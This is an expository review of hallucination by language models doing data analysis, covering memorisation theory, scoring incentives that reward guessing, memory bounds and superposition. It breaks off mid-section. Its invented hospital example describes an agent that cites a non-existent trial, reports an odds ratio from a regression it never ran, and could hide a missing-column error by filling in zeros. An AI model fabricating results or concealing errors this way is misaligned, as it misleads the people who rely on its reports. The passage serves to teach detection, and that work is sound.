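# Hallucination in data analysis by language models: memorisation, superposition and external verification

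## What hallucination means when a model analyses data

In research on language models, a hallucination is output presented as fact that neither the world nor the supplied data and records support. Early researchers in natural language processing used the word for text that departed from its source, such as a summary with a detail that wasn't in the article. The term has since broadened, and people now use language models to propose hypotheses, write and run code, and draft the paper that presents the results. An unsupported statement can enter at any of these stages. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond fabrication* that readers of such a paper often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it. People can then use a wrong number, unchecked, to decide what to fund or publish.

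### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Repeating this thousands of times produces an essay or a program. Because the pick is usually random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

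The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In pretraining, the first phase of training, an algorithm works through passages from the web, books and code. It compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that follows, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers then continue the training with examples of good answers and with rewards for answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Its activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a text, change from one request to the next. The context window is the text that the model can process at one time. It includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far, any pasted tables and any output from the model's tools.

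A fact in a model's answer can come from its weights, which were set in training, or from text that a user or tool put in the context window. A data analysis should take its numbers from the context window and the underlying files, but next-token prediction does not ensure that it does.

Next-token prediction also does not test whether a sentence is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. The chatbots confidently answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained, which means replying that the answer is unknown or that the task cannot be done.

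### The stages of an analysis

A data-analysis agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as code execution and file access to carry out an analysis. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, write the course of its work as a sequence:

$$(a_1, o_1, D_1), (a_2, o_2, D_2), \dots, (a_n, o_n, D_n), R$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's $i$-th action, such as a database query, $D_i$ is the state of the data after that action, $o_i$ is what the agent gets back, and $R$ is the final output, such as a chart or report. $o_i$ is only a partial view of $D_i$. An agent that prints the first five rows of a table has only those rows in its context window, and anything it outputs about the others is an inference until it runs more code.

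In scientific work the loop runs from hypothesis to plan, code, result and interpretation, and the interpretation may prompt a new hypothesis. Surveys divide the loop differently. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman and Bhuiyan, 2025) maps forty-five systems onto six stages, from understanding the business problem to monitoring a deployed model. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter loop of hypothesis, experiment and observation. The five-stage loop above is useful for tracing errors because each stage leaves a different record to check.

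Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that an agent's hallucination often spans several steps, so that a misreading of the data enters the agent's memory and shapes its next plan. Many such errors trigger no warning. Zhou and colleagues call a run a silent failure if it ends without an error message but gives a wrong or incomplete output, as when a program averages the wrong column.

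### Errors about the world and errors about the data

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) cites a common definition of hallucination, "content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and notes that the term now covers a wide range of failures. Surveys usually divide these into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Factuality hallucinations conflict with verifiable facts about the world, in wording that Lin and colleagues adopt from earlier work, while faithfulness hallucinations depart from what the user supplied.

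*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that a test of factuality requires an outside reference, whereas a test of faithfulness can use the evidence the model was supposed to rely on. In data analysis that evidence is usually a file, which makes faithfulness easier to check. A number can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a hospital's own table gives a readmission rate of 21%, the national rate is 15%, and an agent reports 15% as the hospital's rate. This is a hallucination even though 15% is the correct national rate, because the agent's claim was about the table.

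Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) checks claims that go beyond the input against the model's training data, and would not count an answer that is wrong only because the world has changed since. That rule is sensible for studying how models fail. But an outdated figure misleads the reader of an analysis as much as an invented one, which is a reason to keep checking such claims against current facts.

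Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only a confident error should count as a hallucination, so a model that outputs "I don't know" has not hallucinated. They audited papers from five major venues with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from admitted uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. As a result, hallucination rates from different papers often measure different things.

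### Fabrication, misattribution and unsupported interpretation

Three more specific errors can occur within an analysis. Fabrication is reporting a value, step or source that the agent never obtained or produced. Misattribution is reporting a real value as the result of the wrong experiment, metric, run or statistic. An unsupported interpretation is a conclusion that does not follow from the results, even if the results are correct.

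A case from Alfaqeeh and colleagues shows why fabrication and misattribution need separate names. One agent's paper gave 0.1000 as the result for a "matched raw-sensor encoder". The value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search finds it. But the entry that best fits the sentence is a configuration setting, and human annotators labelled the claim "wrong source". They labelled another claim, an entropy of 0.8749 bits, "traceable", because an output file held the value 0.87487 under that quantity's name. A useful check therefore has to establish which run produced a number, using a record of its provenance (the data, code and run it came from).

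Fabrication is hard to prove. When no available file supports a value, Alfaqeeh and colleagues label it "not found" rather than fabricated, because the agent may have computed the value without saving it. Proving fabrication would require a complete log of the agent's steps, none of which could have produced the value.

### An invented example: 200 hospital patients

The following case is invented. A hospital gives an agent a table of 200 adult patients and asks how it could reduce readmissions. The columns hold each patient's age, ward and length of stay, whether a nurse telephoned after discharge, and whether the patient came back within 30 days. The counts are these:

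| Length of stay | Readmitted, telephoned patients | Readmitted, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | 6 of 60 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| More than 3 days | 6 of 20 (30%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| All patients | 12 of 80 (15%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |

The agent begins with the hypothesis that telephone calls reduce readmissions, and claims that a 2019 trial with 4,000 patients showed this. The trial does not exist. The citation is a fabrication and an error about the world, and nothing in the table could reveal it. A search of a bibliographic database would reveal it, provided that someone reads any paper with a similar title. The hypothesis can still be tested against the table without the citation.

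The agent plans to compare the two groups after adjusting for smoking, but the table has no smoking column, so the plan is unfaithful to the supplied data. Comparing the plan with a list of the column names exposes the mistake before any code runs. Some agents make this kind of check themselves. PV-SQL, a system described by Zhou and colleagues, issues tentative database queries and uses the resulting errors to find its wrong assumptions about the columns. Code that uses a missing column normally stops with an error anyway. A repair is dangerous when it hides that error, for instance by creating a smoking column and filling it with zeros. The code then runs, and finding the invented data requires comparing the table before and after the repair, or reading the code.

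In the results section, the agent states that a logistic regression gave an odds ratio of 0.48, meaning that the odds of readmission for telephoned patients were about half those for the others. The figure is believable because the raw counts give a similar odds ratio of (12/68) ÷ (30/90), or about 0.53. But the execution log shows that the agent never ran a regression, and no command in the log could have returned 0.48. If the agent had instead written that 21% of telephoned patients were readmitted, a search of the output would have found 21% and missed the error, because that figure is the rate for all patients (42 of 200). To catch this kind of error, a checker must compare the group that the sentence describes with the group that the code counted.

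The agent concludes that telephone calls prevent readmissions, which is an unsupported interpretation of correct figures. Its readmission rates, 15% for patients who were called and 25% for the others, match the log. But the nurses mostly called patients with short stays, who seldom come back anyway. Splitting the table by length of stay shows that, within each group, called patients returned exactly as often as the others, so the whole ten-point gap comes from which patients were called. Even if the gap had remained within the groups, some unrecorded difference between the patients could have explained it, so the proper test would be a trial that assigned calls at random.

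### When a hypothesis is a hallucination

A new hypothesis is meant to go beyond the evidence, so being unproven doesn't make it a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues describe discovery as a search in which scientists propose ideas and then verify or falsify them by experiment. In one of their examples, researchers prompted a model for new drug combinations against a line of breast-cancer cells and then ran the experiments. They also ask whether hallucinations might supply novel conjectures, which a model could rank for testing, and they call this unexplored territory. A hypothesis that fails its test is still an ordinary scientific result if the agent presented it as a guess.

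An agent hallucinates when it states an untested hypothesis as fact, for example by writing "calls reduce readmissions" instead of "calls may reduce readmissions". A false claim that supports the hypothesis, like the non-existent trial, is also a hallucination. So is a false claim about its novelty, such as "nobody has studied this before", which a literature search can refute. A hypothesis can also presuppose something that the data rule out. For example, a hypothesis about how calls affect the hospital's child patients in this table presupposes that there are some, but the table contains only adults.

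### Errors that vary and errors that stay the same

Ask a model several times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and it may sometimes output KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues use this example to introduce errors that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. To detect them, they sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing and measure the spread, which they call semantic entropy. In its simplest form it is

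$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If six answers out of ten name G12C and four name G12D, $H$ is about 0.67. If all ten agree, $H$ is zero. Over 30 combinations of task and model, the method separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Ten identical wrong answers also give an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's default answer and that answer was wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than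 chance, on self-consistent errors. Larger models in the families they tested made far fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose a little. The study used short questions and models that are now old, so the rates may not apply to current agents, but agreement between samples still cannot reveal an error that all the samples share.

A different model can often reveal a stable error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error.

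How stable an error looks also depends on what the tester varies. Kim and colleagues varied the wording of each question, the instructions and the sampling settings, and found that for many questions a model had got wrong, it answered correctly under at least one variant. Trying about ten rewordings takes little effort and is worth doing early. Kim and colleagues call the errors that persist under every variant "confabulations", which is confusing because Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary. On the two small models Kim and colleagues tested, only methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a clearly meaningful share of the persistent errors, about 20%.

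Persistent errors therefore call for external verification, which means checking the output against data, executed code, logs, experiments, a proof checker or a person rather than relying on the model's own judgement. In the hospital example, if the agent was making up the odds ratio, five runs would probably produce five different values, and the disagreement would reveal the fabrication. But the agent could easily repeat its causal reading of the telephone calls in all five runs.

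### Proposed causes

One proposed cause of hallucination is superposition, in which a layer of a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, usually modelled as a direction in the network's activation space, and in superposition these directions overlap. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting interference, in which one active feature produces a false signal in the reading of another. The proposal is that some of these false signals lead to false statements.

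Another explanation starts from memorisation, in which a model stores particular items from its training data in its weights, as opposed to learning general patterns. A model can learn the patterns of grammar from many examples, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that pretraining on such arbitrary facts leads to errors when many of them appear only once in the training data.

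## Theory: why limited memory leads a model to assert falsehoods

### Generating valid text and recognising it

Kalai and colleagues reach their result by comparing two tasks, generating text and judging whether a text is valid. Any language model can do the judging, because it assigns a probability to every text, and a cut-off on that probability gives a yes or no. They prove that a model that judges badly in this way must also generate errors.

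Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training data contain only valid texts, so mistakes on the web play no part in the argument. The judging test is an even mixture of valid texts, drawn as they occur in training, and errors picked uniformly at random. The model labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

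$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the chance that a generated text is an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of "is it valid?" test items that the model labels wrongly. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

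The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts above the cut-off and their actual share of the training distribution. A weather forecaster is well calibrated in this sense if, on days with a high forecast chance of rain, it rains about as often as forecast.

The proof treats the two kinds of labelling mistake separately. If the model labels an error as valid, that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate. When the model labels valid texts as errors, those texts have some total probability in the training distribution, and a calibrated model places about the same total below the cut-off. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of probability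 there, since the model gives each one $1/|E|$ or less, so the rest must fall on errors.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the training loss, so training would normally correct the error. This argument applies only to the pretrained model. Later training on human preferences or test results can break the calibration, and Kalai and colleagues think it should.

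### Facts that appear once

The bound matters only where judging is hard, as it is for facts without a pattern. For these, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that "I don't know" always counts as valid. They define the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, as the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

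$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. Their example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms are negligible only for large training sets. With a hundred million examples the floor is 18% before subtracting $\delta$, and with one million it is about 8%.

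The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, called the singleton rate, sets a floor on the model's error rate even if the model remembers all of them. The reason is an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample that occurs exactly once approximates the chance that the next draw will be something new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur once, roughly a fifth of later questions will concern people whose birthdays never occurred in it, and the model gets those questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the floor is nearly exact.

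A model that abstained on every unseen birthday would make no errors. The bound allows this because the training text answers such questions, so a model that never does is badly calibrated and has a large $\delta$. The theorem therefore shows only that a calibrated model must make some errors on unseen facts. Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier theorem in 2024 that did not cover prompts or abstention. The four-author version appeared as a preprint in 2025. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely corroborated the predicted link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

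### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Calibration explains errors in a pretrained model, but the models people use have had much more training. Kalai and colleagues argue that these models still guess because developers select them by accuracy, which scores an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose that a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it guesses, it can expect 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones. If it abstains when unsure, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Accuracy ranks the guesser higher, by 64 to 60. Subtract a point for each wrong answer and the guesser falls to 28, while the abstainer keeps its 60. In general, with a penalty of $L$ points per error and a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

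$$p - L(1-p)$$

which exceeds the zero for abstaining only if $p > L/(1+L)$. With no penalty, any chance above zero justifies a guess. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 75%.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, despite making many more errors. When the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its errors rose to 76.7%. Because the model's weights, and therefore its memory, were the same in both runs, the difference came from how readily it guessed.

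Only one of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They propose that each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer. To test the idea, they gave four models a safeguard that generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. With no scoring rule in the question, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would drop it. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

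The experiment is good evidence about which methods a scoring rule favours, but no model was trained under both rules. The claim that hallucination persists because of leaderboards is therefore still an inference from developers' incentives, though a plausible one. A data-analysis benchmark would create the same incentive if it gave no credit for reporting that a table lacks the necessary column.

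### Storing facts as a membership test

The singleton theorem does not easily explain invented references. Authors publicise their work, so most papers appear many times in the training data, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the singleton rate should therefore be low for references, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) analyses what happens when the model's memory is too small.

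The theory assumes a large universe of plausible claims, of which $n$ are facts. The model sees every fact in training, and every other claim counts as false. This is much easier than the real task, because no fact is unseen and the model could in principle reject every claim it had not stored. However, the model must compress what it learned about the facts into a limited number of bits. When later given a claim, it returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. A hallucination is a non-fact that receives a high score.

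Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores on facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution on non-facts. The theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

The divergence is an average over the scores that facts receive. The quantity averaged is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of score $x$ among facts divided by its probability among non-facts. It is zero if facts and non-facts have the same distribution of scores, and infinite if facts sometimes get a score that non-facts never get.

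Guo and Li prove that as facts become a vanishing fraction of all claims, the least memory that achieves given error rates is $n \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \| \mu_N)$ bits, plus an amount that is negligible per fact. Here $\mu_K$ and $\mu_N$ are the distributions of scores for facts and non-facts, chosen to minimise the divergence while meeting those error rates. Roughly, a claim about which the model has stored nothing gets a score drawn from $\mu_N$. The chance that $n$ such draws would look like scores for facts is about $2^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the model must store about $n\,\mathrm{KL}$ bits to give the facts those scores.

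### A filter with a 1% error rate

The simplest case is a filter that answers only yes or no. Programmers already use such filters, the best known being the Bloom filter, to save memory when an occasional false match does no harm. Suppose that a filter accepts every fact and also accepts 1% of non-facts. All the facts score 1, and a non-fact scores 1 with probability 0.01, so the sum has a single term:

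$$\mathrm{KL} = 1 \cdot \log_2 \frac{1}{0.01} = \log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits per fact}$$

Suppose there are one million facts among one billion plausible claims. The filter accepts all the facts and about ten million falsehoods, so only one in eleven of the claims it accepts is true. The table gives the memory required for other error rates, using the version of Guo and Li's bound for a finite universe of claims.

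| Share of falsehoods accepted | Memory per fact | Falsehoods accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 100 million |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 9.4 bits | 1 million |
| None | 11.4 bits | 0 |

The one-in-eleven figure is calculated as if users asked about every claim once. Real users ask about some claims far more often than others, so the figure does not predict how often a chatbot will assert falsehoods.

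Perfect storage is practical in this example, since it takes less than twice the memory of the 1% filter, but it needs more memory per string as the universe grows. Picking out about 15,000 strings from all possible 15-letter strings without a mistake takes about 58 bits per string. In the limit that Guo and Li study, no finite memory per fact can eliminate false acceptances unless the filter rejects everything.

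The other way to save memory is to forget some facts. In the example with a billion claims, 6.6 bits per fact would also be enough for a filter that kept about 60% of the facts and accepted no falsehoods. Limited memory forces errors of some kind, but does not by itself determine whether the model forgets true claims or accepts false ones.

Guo and Li's explanation for why a model would accept falsehoods depends on logarithmic loss, which is standard in training. A fact given confidence $\hat{x}$ adds $-\ln \hat{x}$ to the loss, so giving a fact zero confidence makes the loss infinite. They prove that, under this loss, the most memory-efficient solution gives every fact the same high confidence, gives a fraction $q$ of non-facts that same confidence, and gives the rest zero. The memory per fact is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so $q$ depends only on the memory available per fact. At two bits per fact,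 a quarter of the non-facts would receive the same confidence as facts.

Raising the confidence threshold cannot remove these errors, because any threshold low enough to include a fact also includes them. If real models came close to this solution, their confidence would be useless for catching this kind of falsehood, and a checker would need information from outside the model.

### Experiments on random strings and ISBNs

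Guo and Li tested whether networks behave this way by training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to recognise 15,145 random 15-letter strings. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters (weights). At every training step, each network processed all the true strings and an equal number of new random ones.

Some of the false strings received the same high confidence as the true ones, as the theorem predicts. In the network with one parameter per string, the divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Giving more weight to the true strings during training improved recall but sharply increased false acceptances. The excess over the minimum was larger when true strings were common. It was 40% when they made up 30% of all possible strings, in runs that weighted true and false strings equally.

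A second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. Guo and Li kept its original weights fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to recognise 10,000 items. In some runs the items were random 13-digit numbers, and in others they were real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had a real four-digit prefix and a correct check digit, so they looked genuine. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. The ISBN runs did no better than the random-number runs, which suggests that the model's existing knowledge of ISBNs saved no measurable memory. One ISBN run stored about 3.4 bits per item, and even a perfect filter with that much memory would accept roughly one false ISBN in eleven.

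These results show that networks trained on this task come fairly close to the theoretical optimum. The task is artificial, though, because each network learned from examples labelled true or false and produced a score, whereas a chatbot learns mainly by predicting text. Guo and Li cite a study closer to ordinary use, in which Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models to generate 400,000 synthetic personal profiles. For people who appeared only four times in training, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right about 40% of the time, and a model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. The models produced fluent, false profiles instead of leaving blanks.

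### How much a model can store

The limit depends on how much information each parameter can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information and has no pattern that could be used to compress it. They measured memorisation as the reduction in the number of bits needed to encode the sequences when the trained model was used. As the training set grew, the total reduction rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

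The models in that measurement had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The measured capacity is a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data. When Morris and colleagues doubled the number of bits in each weight from 16 to 32, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other methods give lower figures. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates of 2 bits per parameter for knowledge that appears 1,000 times in training and 1 bit for knowledge that appears 100 times. Compressing each weight to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels, using a method based on that of Morris and colleagues. Capacity seems to grow in proportion to model size in each setting, but no single constant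 applies to all of them.

Guo and Li's small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter, while their adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27. Guo and Li attribute the gap to the limited changes an adapter can make. But *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so task and training details probably matter as well.

If 3.6 bits per parameter held at larger sizes, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Much of that text is repetitive or predictable enough for a model to reproduce from general patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then stored less about each passage and began to generalise.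 The theory of superposition addresses how a network arranges what it stores, perhaps in overlapping directions.

One objection to the memory explanation is that commercial models are far larger than they need to be to store a million facts. At 6.6 bits each, those facts take less than a megabyte, or about 3.3 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Guo and Li answer that a model first learns grammar, reasoning and other patterns, which reduce the training loss more, and that random facts get only the capacity left over. They prove that both kinds of knowledge share one limited capacity, but their evidence for how little is left comes from models much smaller than commercial ones.

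Tests of recall in larger models support some kind of limit. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) put 1,400 questions of varying obscurity to 93 models with published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models of a given size did not recall measurably more than older ones, although other research has found that reasoning ability per parameter improves quickly. Even the 1.6-trillion-parameter model could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, which is the kind of fact an agent needs to write a literature review from memory.

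### When the data are in the context window

Both theorems concern arbitrary facts that a model must produce from its weights. In the hospital example, the 200 patient records are in a file, and the agent can read them or run code on them. Guo and Li note that memory is no longer the limiting factor when a system retrieves information from outside the model. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about arbitrary facts does not apply either, because the agent can count the telephoned patients who returned.

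Models can still make mistakes when counting, and Kalai and colleagues give a separate bound on errors for models that represent a problem badly. Their example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it cannot distinguish between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. An agent that has printed only part of a table also lacks information, but it can run more code to get the rest.

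The theorems explain some errors in an analysis much better than others. They account well for the non-existent 2019 trial, since the agent recalled a bibliographic detail without looking it up. They are a poor explanation for the odds ratio of 0.48, because the agent could have run the regression. A habit of guessing, learned under accuracy scoring, is a more likely cause. The causal claim about telephone calls is a mistake in reasoning, which neither theorem covers. Even when given the data, the model may repeat a remembered value instead of using them.

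### How widely guessing varies

The company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, it was 51% in September on the version of the test then in use (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

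For a model that answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, a hallucination rate of 51% means about 20 wrong answers, and a rate of 4% means one or two. The choice of score can also reverse a ranking, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. Claude Fable 5.1 led the November 1 results on accuracy with 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon led on the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, by 54 points to 46. Those figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

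Differences in memory are unlikely to explain such a spread. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate was down from its predecessor's 92%, while its accuracy was only modestly higher. On an earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, so a low rate evidently does not require a large memory. A low rate alone does not make a model useful, however, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

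Guo and Li cite several papers claiming that hallucination is inevitable, including one by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), which treats language models as computable functions and argues that no such function can be right about everything. Gaps in knowledge are unavoidable, since no model has seen every fact or has room to store them all. But a model can abstain instead of filling a gap with a false statement, and neither Kalai and colleagues' theorem nor Guo and Li's rules this out. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to calibrated models, and later training can make a model abstain more often than a calibrated one would. Guo and Li's theorem allows for a model that forgets more and accepts fewer falsehoods. With limited memory, however, abstaining more means withholding some correct answers, unless the model can look them up.

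## Superposition: overlapping representations and the errors they predict

Research on superposition tries to predict which questions a model will get wrong, whereas the theorems about memory concern how many falsehoods it must produce or accept. If a network represents its features as overlapping directions, it should confuse some combinations of features more often than others, and the angles between the directions should indicate which.

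### How one feature interferes with another

At every layer, a language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, the activation vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the list has 3,072 entries. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write this vector as a weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, such as "this text is in French", and $w_i$ is its direction. A later layer can read feature $i$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $w_i$. If every direction has length 1, the reading is

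$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$. The first term is the true strength, and the sum is the interference. Two directions at right angles do not interfere, because the cosine of 90 degrees is zero. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so a layer with more features than dimensions must let some of them overlap.

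For example, a model could represent five features in two dimensions, with directions spaced evenly at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The table shows each feature's reading when every active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 | Reads 4 | Reads 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
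| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the last row, features 1 and 3 nearly cancel each other, while feature 2, which is absent, gives the highest reading. The sum of the two active directions points exactly along direction 2 and has a length of 0.62. A weak feature 2 on its own would produce the same activation vector, so later layers could not distinguish the two cases. No other arrangement would reduce the sum of squared overlaps, because the pentagon attains the lower bound given by Shi and colleagues, which is 7.5 for five directions in a plane (counting each pair in both orders).

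A network can remove much of the weaker interference. Many layers add a constant called a bias and then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With a bias of −0.31, the first row becomes 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest, which is correct except that the value for feature 1 is too low. The second row becomes 1 for features 1 and 2 and zero for the others. The third row is still wrong, because features 1 and 3 become zero and only the absent feature 2 remains, at 0.31.

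These failures occur only when at least two features are active, so they are rare if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the five features is independently active in 5% of inputs, about one in ten inputs with any active feature has two or more. If each is active in 1%, the figure falls to one in fifty.

### Why training produces overlap

A smaller example shows why storing features with some interference can reduce errors. Suppose that a layer has one dimension for two independent yes-or-no features, each present in a share $p$ of inputs. If the network stores one feature and ignores the other, it makes an average of $p$ errors per input. If it stores them as +1 and −1 instead, a ReLU can read both correctly unless they occur together and cancel out. This causes two errors in a share $p^2$ of inputs, for an average of $2p^2$ per input, which is lower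 than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 5\%$, the average is 0.005 instead of 0.05.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can find such arrangements unaided. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was usually zero, and trained a small network to squeeze them into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

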